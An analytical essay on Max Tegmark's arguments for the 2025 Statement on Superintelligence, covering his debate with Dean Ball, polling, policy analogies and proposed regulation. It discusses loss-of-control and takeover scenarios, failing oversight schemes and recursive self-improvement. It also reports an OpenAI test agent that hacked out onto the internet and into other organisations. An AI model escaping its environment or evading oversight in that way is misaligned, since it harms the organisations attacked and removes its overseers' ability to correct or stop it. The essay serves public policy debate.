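# Max Tegmark's public case for the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

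## The statement and Tegmark's argument that superintelligence would escape control

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a one-sentence, 30-word open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 22 October 2025. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that campaigns against extreme risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, FLI writes that many leading AI companies aim, within the coming decade, to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It also lists the worries this raises, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

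Max Tegmark, president and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose research has centred on AI for about eight years. FLI's earlier open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but none of the major companies paused, as O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP) in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. The 2025 statement instead calls for a prohibition with no end date, which would last until both of its conditions are met.

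FLI specifies no way to measure either condition, and its definition of superintelligence varies. Its press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Chase Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition well before it met the preamble's. (FLI's website dates the release 27 March 2026, but the launch took place on 22 October 2025.) The looseness is partly deliberate. Tegmark (2025) explained in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, that experts and legislators should settle the legal wording later, once the political will for a ban exists. One commenter on the post, who works at OpenAI, thought a prohibition would push development into secrecy. Another would gladly have signed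 the first condition alone, but distrusted polls and votes as a way to make a critical decision.

### Who signed, and where Tegmark made the case

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, for widely different reasons. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI developers, and none accepted. Marco Werman, interviewing Tegmark for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, listed Barack Obama among the signatories, apparently by mistake. FLI's release and the AP report both name Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, but not Obama.

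The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025, according to its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Its later totals conflict. The statement's site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while another FLI page showed 134,015 in August.

Tegmark argued for the statement mostly in conversation. On launch day he spoke to AP and, a few hours after the release, to Beck, whose programme published the interview as *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*. His interview with The World followed on 27 October, and the LessWrong post is also from October. The longest conversation was a debate of more than an hour and a half with Dean Ball, which the podcast host Liron Shapira published on 21 November as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball, a senior fellow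 at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Andrea Miotti made a similar case to Tegmark's in a TIME essay that November, *The AI Ban We Need*.

### From biological computers to a new species

Tegmark's argument starts from the premise that the brain is "a biological computer". If so, he told Ball, no law of physics prevents people from building computers that are dramatically better at every task. Ball agreed in his opening statement that the laws of physics do not rule out AI systems that could seriously endanger people. But the premise concerns only whether superintelligence is possible, not when or how people might build it. On timing, Tegmark cites the field's record of bad forecasts. Six years before the debate, he said, most professors he knew thought AI was decades from handling language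 and basic knowledge at human level, and ChatGPT proved them wrong. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure superintelligence is far off, but it does not show that the remaining steps will come as quickly.

Tegmark's next premise is that "intelligence gives power". In his interview with The World, he asked listeners to picture a zoo. The tigers are in cages, although they are stronger than humans, because humans are smarter. A lion cannot predict how people will trick it or understand how a rifle works. His other example was the "North American black rhino", which he said people drove to extinction within recent decades. No such animal existed, and he presumably meant the western black rhinoceros of Africa. Tegmark also cited Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, who in 1951 expected that machines much smarter than people would end up in charge. Tegmark called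 this the "default outcome", which is his paraphrase of Turing.

Ball complained in the debate that nobody had given persuasive evidence of how, mechanically, AI would cause extinction. The lion and Tegmark's other animal examples amount to an answer to critics who ask for a mechanism, which is that the weaker side cannot describe beforehand how it will lose. That is plausible, but it also makes the danger hard to test for.

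The comparison is also weak because tigers did not build humans or influence what humans would want, whereas developers train their systems and try to shape their aims. The zoo example therefore shows what a smarter species can do to a weaker one, but not what it would want to do. Tegmark discussed motives in an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, which InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reported in Ukrainian. He said that people keep horses because they find them useful or likeable, and kill ants that get in the way. He imagined robots that decide to cover California with data centres, and residents who try to stop them from demolishing houses. On this account, machines could harm people without hating them if people obstructed their plans.

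Tegmark argues that machines would become rivals to humans once they could make more of themselves. He told Ball to imagine huge numbers of humanoid robots that outdo people at all jobs, including research, mining and building robot factories. These robots could build more robots and would no longer need humans. He argued that people would then have built a new species rather than a new technology like the printing press. He defined a species for Keating as an entity that can preserve its complexity and copy itself. A biologist would want a stricter definition, but the argument depends less on whether the robots count as a species than on whether they can do without people. People keep some control over AI systems that rely on them to run power stations and replace chips, but they would lose it if robots ran the whole supply chain.

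Werman asked whether people could just pull the plug. Tegmark said no, and compared the idea to unplugging a heat-seeking missile that is already chasing your plane. The comparison assumes the hard part of the argument, that the system gets beyond its owner's reach before anyone acts. A small case of that kind occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, an AI system that pursues a task on its own, had spent four and a half days on a test and then hacked its way onto the open internet and into four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark called it a "canary in the coal mine" and granted that it did no enormous harm. The incident shows that an AI system can leave a test environment without permission, but not that one could keep itself running against determined opposition.

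The last premise is that nobody knows how to control such machines. Tegmark told Ball there is broad scientific consensus that the control problem, also called the alignment problem, remains unsolved, and that researchers are closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it. He concludes that if companies build superintelligence before anyone solves this problem, people will probably lose control, meaning they can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Extinction is one way this could end, but it is not his only concern. He told Werman that even if humanity survives, he wants his two-year-old son to have a meaningful future and does not want people to become economically obsolete.

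### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Ball mainly objected that in debates about AI doom, one side usually assumes its conclusions. He said that "superintelligence" has many meanings and only one of them implies disaster. He described a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences and AI research itself, and reasons about law and writes code better than any human. He thought such a system would count as superintelligent. He expected it by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the risks that worry Tegmark.

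Tegmark answered that the term has a history. Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good, he said, had in mind machines that do everything far better than people, including AI research and building robot factories, and the risk comes from those abilities. This answers the charge of vagueness, but it also concedes something to Ball, because the definition already includes most of the danger. A machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at hacking, persuasion and strategy. The argument is therefore sound mainly as a conditional claim that if developers build such a machine without a means of control, people will have little left to bargain with. The definition cannot settle the factual question of whether anyone is about to build that machine rather than the impressive but manageable system Ball described. FLI's looser wording, which refers to "most" cognitive tasks, adds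 to the problem because Ball's harmless system might well meet it.

Ball also challenged Tegmark's use of company timelines. Tegmark had quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as speaking of a thousand days to superintelligence, but had also complained that people in the industry keep redefining such words. Ball said Tegmark had to choose between the two. Tegmark replied that he would worry about superintelligence whether it took three years or ten.

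### Self-improvement without people

The liveliest exchange was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems with less and less human involvement, or none. Ball argued that this is nothing new, since people already use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. He said that every general-purpose technology helps improve itself in this way, often at a faster than linear rate, but that the process has never gone out of control.

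Tegmark agreed with the history but said it left out that "there have always been humans in the loop." In an exploding nuclear bomb, one uranium atom splits, then two, then four, then eight, with no person to slow the process. Earlier technologies never grew that explosively because people slowed them down. He suggested that machines that think a hundred times faster than humans and copy knowledge instantly could achieve more in a month than people had in a thousand years. The idea comes from Good, who, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

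The reply defeats Ball's argument from precedent, since a record made entirely with humans in the loop cannot show what happens without them, but it does not establish that an explosion would follow. A chain reaction runs away only if each split sets off, on average, more than one further split, and something similar holds for AI research. If each round of improvement is twice as large as the one before, the gain per round grows about a thousandfold after ten doublings. But if each round yields only nine tenths of the previous one, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain, however many rounds there are. Taking people out removes a source of delay, but good ideas may still get harder to find, and experiments still need chips and time. Tegmark's analogy gives no reason to expect growing rounds of improvement rather than shrinking ones.

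Recursive self-improvement has become less speculative since the debate. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball (2026) wrote in February that America's leading laboratories had begun to automate large fractions of their research and engineering, and called this probably the most important thing that would happen in AI over the coming year. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* he cited OpenAI's report that early versions of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped to train and deploy later ones. Ball now treats this feedback loop as real and important, though that doesn't mean he expects catastrophe. CSET notes that other observers see something more mundane, AI tools used in research that people still direct. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) proposes building AI that does research with humans rather than replacing them, partly so that humans can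 steer it. Tegmark wants a legal limit, and in July 2026 he told Democracy Now! that nobody should be allowed to do recursive self-improvement, which in its full form would mean pressing a button on one model and coming back later to find its successor.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, posted on 10 September 2026, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligent machines, that they may not be possible, and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. He dismissed the claim that models will work out the rest for themselves as a trope futurists have repeated since the 1960s. His objection addresses the weakest step in Tegmark's argument, from what physics allows to what engineers can build. But Newport asserts this gap without demonstrating it, and the age of Good's idea is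 weak evidence against it now that laboratories use models to build their successors. Newport's policy conclusion is closer to Tegmark's than his title suggests. He blames the Hugging Face attack on reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence, and wants outside intervention to make the companies change course.

### Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90%

Shapira asked both debaters for their probability of doom. Ball put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that", which Shapira later misquoted as 0.1%. Tegmark said it was "definitely over 90% that we lose control" if the United States continues to have nothing like an "FDA for AI", by which he means independent experts who must approve powerful systems before release.

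Ball's and Tegmark's estimates differ more than their views do, because Ball was estimating the chance of a takeover with mass death, and Tegmark the chance of a loss of control, which people might survive. Ball thinks forecasters wrongly treat AI as a meteor striking a society that doesn't react. He expects people to adapt, and doubts that OpenAI, Google or their rivals would release a model that looked able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that a company may not realise what it has built, and that some chief executives already accept sizeable odds of disaster. Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be a warning and enough time to act on it.

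Neither man derived his number from data. Tegmark came closest, citing a paper in which he and three MIT students modelled one popular scheme for overseeing superintelligence and found that it failed 92% of the time in what he called their most optimistic scenario. That result depends on the model's assumptions and covers only one scheme, so it is not a forecast. Developers may combine several safeguards or find better ones, and a failure of oversight need not mean that people lose control for good. Still, anyone who relies on that scheme alone needs to account for the figure, and Tegmark invited people with better ideas to publish them for scrutiny.

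His 90% figure also applies only if governments do nothing, which he does not expect. He told Ball he was "actually quite optimistic", because he thinks China's leaders will not let a company build something that could overthrow them, and because a growing number of American security officials have begun to see superintelligence as a threat in its own right.

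## Making the race to superintelligence socially unacceptable

Tegmark does not expect the heads of AI companies to stop voluntarily. He told O'Brien that he felt for them because they are "stuck in this race to the bottom" and fear that a rival will overtake them. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to competitors that keep going, so even an executive who fears superintelligence has a reason to keep building. A rule binding every company would remove that reason, but only a government can impose one. Tegmark therefore wants to stigmatise the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in."

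Tegmark's interviews and LessWrong post together describe a four-step plan. Campaigners show that opposition is broad, and they end the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. This creates the political will for a ban, and experts and legislators then draft the law.

The statement is mainly meant to accomplish the first step. According to its preamble, it aims to create "common knowledge" of opposition, meaning that people who oppose the race know that others do too. According to Blaze Media's *Max Tegmark tells Glenn Beck how we halt the AI overlords* (2025), many opponents stay silent because they feel powerless or expect others to call them Luddites. Someone who sees a retired admiral and a former Irish president among the signatories has less reason to worry about being called a Luddite.

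Tegmark told Beck that company lobbyists keep saying nobody can stop the technology, and called this "the number one psy-op trick in the book". He told The World that chief executives, several of whom he has known for years, say in private that superintelligence is coming anyway and is so dangerous that only they can build it safely. An executive who believes this can feel obliged to race despite fearing the outcome.

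### Signatories with different reasons

FLI prioritized a broad range of signatories over agreement among them. O'Brien reported that it sought out Bannon and Beck to reach Trump's Make America Great Again movement. Another signatory, Susan Rice, is a Democrat. Tegmark said that earlier arguments about AI had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone mainstream.

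The signatories' comments show that they need to agree on little to support the statement. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity and not replace it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants AI tools that help cure diseases, but objects to systems that groom children and make fortunes from advertising. Bengio spoke of how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and wants researchers to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. Russell said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

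These positions are compatible as long as nobody knows how to control superintelligence. If researchers found a way, Bengio and Russell would have grounds to support lifting the prohibition, but Fry might not. Gordon-Levitt's complaints would still apply under a perfectly enforced ban, since an AI system can groom a child without being superintelligent. The list is therefore good evidence that people of very different politics dislike the race, but it gives little indication of which law they would accept.

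It also separates two groups within the AI safety community, the loose network of people who work to prevent AI disasters. In his LessWrong post, Tegmark called them Camp A and Camp B. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first, and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. A 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI hid this difference. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed it, but no chief executive whom Tegmark invited signed the 2025 statement.

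Tegmark warned against assuming that someone belongs to a camp because of where they work. A person at one of the top companies had told him they would sign the statement if they did not fear for their career. He offered to collect pledges from employees who would sign only if five or ten colleagues did too, so that no one would have to go first.

The two camps leave out people such as Ball and Newport, who do not expect the kind of superintelligence Tegmark fears. Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards. That link has since weakened. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were at odds with President Trump over calls for more government oversight, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), although their companies were still competing to build the strongest models.

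### Leaving the wording for later

Critics complained that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Tegmark replied on LessWrong that bans on child pornography came about the same way, with people agreeing that there should be a ban before experts and legislators settled who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. He made a similar argument about child labour in an exchange with Ball on X, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

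Tegmark is right that a campaign can come before a legal text, but his examples involved clear cases from the start, such as a ten-year-old working in a coal mine. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and developers would approach it through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. This makes it harder to postpone answering Ball's further objection that a law must define what it forbids.

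The two conditions also drew criticism. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said people should never build superintelligence. He worried about waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball. thezvi, who also signed, doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

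A bill requires supporters to decide whether they accept specific terms for a ban, which a one-sentence statement does not. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in Congress to prohibit superintelligence permanently, Fortune reported, whereas the statement would allow it once both conditions were met. The bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That clause could ban a deceptive model that is far from superintelligent. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but would not endorse the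 ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

### Human cloning as a precedent

Tegmark points to human cloning as evidence that people can refuse a profitable technology. He asked Werman to imagine the money to be made from a million genetically improved copies of him. He said that after much discussion in the 1970s, scientists and the public found the idea disgusting, and cloning "got super stigmatized and eventually banned". He told Beck that people had feared losing control over their own species.

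Stigma only partly explains why there are no confirmed human clones. Nobody could have cloned a person in the 1970s, and technical difficulty alone explains the absence of clones before the 1990s. Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, the only success in 277 attempts. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, so anyone who tried the technique on humans would have to expect failed pregnancies and sick children. This danger is one source of the disgust at human cloning, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Technical difficulty explains less today, since Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. Stigma probably matters most in this later period.

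The law helps too, though less than Tegmark suggests. Many countries, including the United Kingdom, and a number of American states forbid reproductive cloning, but no US federal statute does. The Food and Drug Administration maintains that nobody may attempt it without the agency's permission, which is a weaker barrier than a criminal ban. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Almost every senator opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on whether to outlaw cloning embryos for medical research as well. This is awkward for a strategy that leaves the wording for later, because near-universal disgust did not produce a federal law once legislators had to decide what it should cover.

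The comparison with human cloning is weakest on demand. Few people would pay for a human clone, since it begins as a baby and takes two decades to grow up, and couples who cannot conceive have other options, such as donor eggs and sperm. Firms do clone pets and livestock, which have buyers and provoke much less disgust. AI companies can sell each improved model within weeks, and governments want the technology for their armies. Cloning is a fair answer to the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable, but it is much weaker evidence that stigma could stop a race in which the competitors are already making money.

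### Public consent and the 95% claim

Tegmark's second argument for a ban does not depend on any estimate of doom. He told The World that everybody needs a say in whether to bring a smarter species to Earth, and that the decision should not fall to "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". Altman has written that people should merge with machines. Tegmark asked what happens if his son, or he and his wife, do not want to.

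A commenter on thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, ever had the public buy-in that the statement demands. Probably few did, but someone who disliked mobile phones could decline to buy one, at least at first, while nobody could opt out of sharing the planet with superintelligence. A different weakness in the argument is that elected leaders may favour the race. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported. Tegmark needs evidence that the public disagrees, and his main evidence is a poll that FLI released with the statement.

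Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he told Beck that less than 5% do. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The firm described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. It also told them that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, which may have made some of them more cautious.

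The firm grouped the answers on superhuman AI as follows:

| Group | Share of adults | Views included |
|---|---|---|
| Not bought in | 64% | Never develop it (30%), or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable (34%) |
| Ambiguous | 16% | No clear position for or against |
| Bought in | 16% | Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% of adults chose "as quickly as possible", an answer FLI treats as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The 95% appears to be everyone else, including the ambiguous group and the roughly 11% of adults who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes. Those people may not want a race, but they do not oppose building it. The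 defensible figure is 64%, and even that combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe.

The poll also found that 73% support slow, heavily regulated development and 12% oppose it. Respondents could support more than one approach. Support for unrestricted development was surprisingly high among people who work in AI and machine learning (52%) and those who knew least about what AI can do (39%).

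Independent polls from 2026 confirm the unease but not the 95%. In an AP-NORC survey that October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Neither figure measures support for a prohibition. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study with a question closer to Tegmark's claim, in which just over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette seems to have run that study too, so it is not an independent check. A majority is enough for Tegmark's strategy, so he risks his credibility unnecessarily by using the inflated number.

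### Whether a stigma has formed

The clearest sign of change inside the industry came on 22 November 2026, when Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the case Tegmark had made against the companies a year earlier. After an Anthropic employee posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, worked out with the company's model Claude, Wang warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He dismissed talk of inevitability as "lazy thinking" and said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026).

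Wang did not say that Meta would stop, and he defended the company's safety work. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Loss of control has become harder to defend in public, but an executive can still say that his company is building superintelligence and expect investors to be pleased.

Some employees have become bolder. Fortune reported that a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill under their own names, whereas Tegmark's contact in 2025 had been afraid to sign a single sentence. Two endorsements are too few to show a trend, but they would be expected if opposing the race were becoming less risky for employees' careers.

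Politicians have shifted as well. Tegmark said in August 2026 that he had seen US policymaking shift more in the past three months than in the past decade. TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026), which quotes him, links the change in public mood to worries about jobs, data centres and children's use of AI. OpenAI's runaway agent had also made headlines that summer. All of this could have happened without the statement, and there is no good evidence that the statement caused it. At most, the signatures made it politically safer for politicians who were already worried to say so.

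The White House has moved in the opposite direction, at least in its language. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order takes its definition from existing AI law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Trump called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", though in early December he conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed a little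 care.

To stigmatise something, campaigners need a name for it that people can learn to dislike. The order turns their word, "superintelligence", into official praise and applies it to all AI, including the medical tools that most signatories want. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near actual superintelligence. Even so, anyone who asks a federal official to support a ban on superintelligence must now first explain that they do not mean all AI.

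## The comparison with medicines, aircraft and other regulated industries

Tegmark tells people who find a ban extreme that governments already forbid the sale of many dangerous products until someone has checked them. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he said that anyone who wants to sell medicines, cars or aircraft must first satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. AI companies have no such duty, and he called this exemption "the most spectacular corporate welfare". He told Beck that the exemption would make them "the only companies in America that don't have to meet any safety standards", Blaze Media reported.

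The first premise holds for new medicines and airliners but not for cars in the United States. Carmakers certify their own models against federal standards, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls. Nearly all software reaches the market without approval. AI companies are therefore not the only exception, and Tegmark has to show that advanced AI should be regulated like medicines rather than like software.

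Tegmark has made the comparison for years. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he asked the US Senate to require independent audits and a licence before companies deploy highly capable AI, with the burden of proof on the developer. He added that regulation protects an industry from its own disasters. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. But Three Mile Island already had a federal licence, so the example supports good oversight more than licensing itself.

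### How an "FDA for AI" would decide

Under Tegmark's proposal, society first names the harms it will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the US government. The company then tests its system and quantifies the risks and benefits, as a drug company does in a clinical trial. Experts with no money at stake weigh the risks against the benefits and either approve the system or send it back to the company.

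The government would let companies decide how to meet the standard. Tegmark expects them to compete to meet it first, as drug companies do, and to spend more on safety as a result. By his rough estimate, the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials and safety.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) favours mandatory review but points out that the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug is a single compound with a known formula, while an AI model's behaviour depends on who uses it, how they have adapted it and what other systems it connects to. Experts would therefore have to approve particular uses of a model, or repeat the review whenever someone changed it.

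### From meltdowns to loss of control

As an example of a numerical standard, Tegmark said that a company must show a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. The US nuclear regulator treats that figure as a guideline rather than a legal limit, but engineers do calculate the risk. At that rate, a fleet of about 95 reactors would have roughly one meltdown a century.

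Engineers calculate a plant's risk of failure from the failure rates of its parts. They know from long operating records how often pumps fail, for example. If a cooling pump fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it, and an independent backup pump fails equally often, both fail once in every 10,000 times.

The equivalent for AI would be the probability that people lose control of a given system during, say, a year of use. Nobody has failure records for that. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards would not work either if a capable system could use the same method to get past both. Testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A failed trial might also cause the loss of control that the tests are meant to rule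 out.

Regulators could measure warning signs instead. Just Security considers hacking the best one to measure, because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. Such a test shows what a system could do if it escaped, but not how likely it is to try to escape.

Ball raised a version of this problem. He said the Federal Aviation Administration asks manufacturers for positive statements about parts, for instance that the turbine blades meet a chemical standard, and about how the company manages risk, rather than for proof that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed, but replied that the government mainly needs the overall figure, such as flight hours per failure, and can let companies choose their alloys. Ball then asked what the positive statements would be for a system as general as AI. Tegmark's oversight paper shows the kind of calculation a company might submit, although the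 scheme it modelled failed far too often to pass. Until researchers can produce a credible number, his standard would in practice block approval. That suits his purpose, but it differs from how regulators treat reactors, which companies can and do get permission to build.

### What happened with thalidomide

Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness around 1960. He told Ball that it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, but that number is wrong. He told Beck that companies could once sell any medicine they liked, and that the government began to regulate the industry because of such tragedies, but it already regulated medicines before thalidomide.

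No company marketed thalidomide in the United States at the time. The law already required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Kelsey, who reviewed the application, refused to approve it because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 American cases and more than 2,500 in Germany. The world total is unknown, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* cites estimates of more than 10,000. Tegmark's figure for the United States alone is about ten times that.

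The 17 American cases came from a trial. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that, while the FDA considered the application, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. The true count may be higher, since US Thalidomide Survivors' *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* says five million doses entered the country and nobody could account for them.

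The real history is better evidence for approval before sale than Tegmark's version, because it shows a reviewer stopping a drug that was already on sale in dozens of countries. "The law did work in this case," the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013). Tegmark's version shows only the harm a bad drug can do.

Other parts of the history fit his case less well. The American thalidomide injuries happened before the FDA had made a decision, in a trial that the law barely regulated. An agency that checked AI models only at release would leave the same gap during testing, which is when OpenAI's runaway agent broke out. Routine screening on rodents had also found thalidomide harmless, so an expert panel could miss a danger if the tests it can ask for don't detect it.

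Strict approval has drawbacks too. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and to get explicit approval. Approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year to 15.7 over the next decade, according to Tantibanchachai. Some of the missing drugs may have been useless, so the fall may overstate the loss, but this is the kind of loss Ball has in mind. The history also gives some support to his view that rules should follow experience, since Congress first gave the FDA power to review safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people.

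### Which systems the law would cover

Ball first objected that a statute must define superintelligence, and that any plausible definition would also cover systems people want, such as his hypothetical GPT-7. He feared that regulators would ban whichever model came after the next one.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence because it can list harms instead. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop a drug that damages kidneys, so the FDA asks companies to report every side effect. He thought the statement was right to be deliberately vague, but he claimed that the law itself would be "quite easy" to write.

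Tegmark is right that a law can leave superintelligence undefined, but developers must still be able to tell from it whether they need approval. His own test, a system that "plausible experts think could cause harm", would leave many of them unsure. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists include a model evading its developer's control. This is close to what Tegmark described, although the Act never mentions superintelligence.

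A badly placed threshold does little damage if it only triggers a duty to publish a report, but much more if it triggers a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of New York's threshold. The limit is low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation to train. People could keep using existing models, but the agreement would ban useful new ones, which is what Ball worries about.

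### Liability, and mistakes nobody can learn from

Ball would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. Health inspectors check the restaurant, he said, but nobody regulates the computers used to deliver its ham. To prevent engineered pandemics, he favours requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, a policy he worked on at the White House. For other harms he relies first on the courts, which can make a company pay if it was reckless or grossly negligent. Standards would develop from those cases over a decade or more.

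Tegmark asked who the company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits work poorly for extreme risks. A pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most victims without compensation. He thought checks such as DNA screening could cover the foreseeable dangers without a general regulator. They may well work for bioweapons, since an attacker needs physical materials, but it is harder to name a similar checkpoint for a system that escapes its developer.

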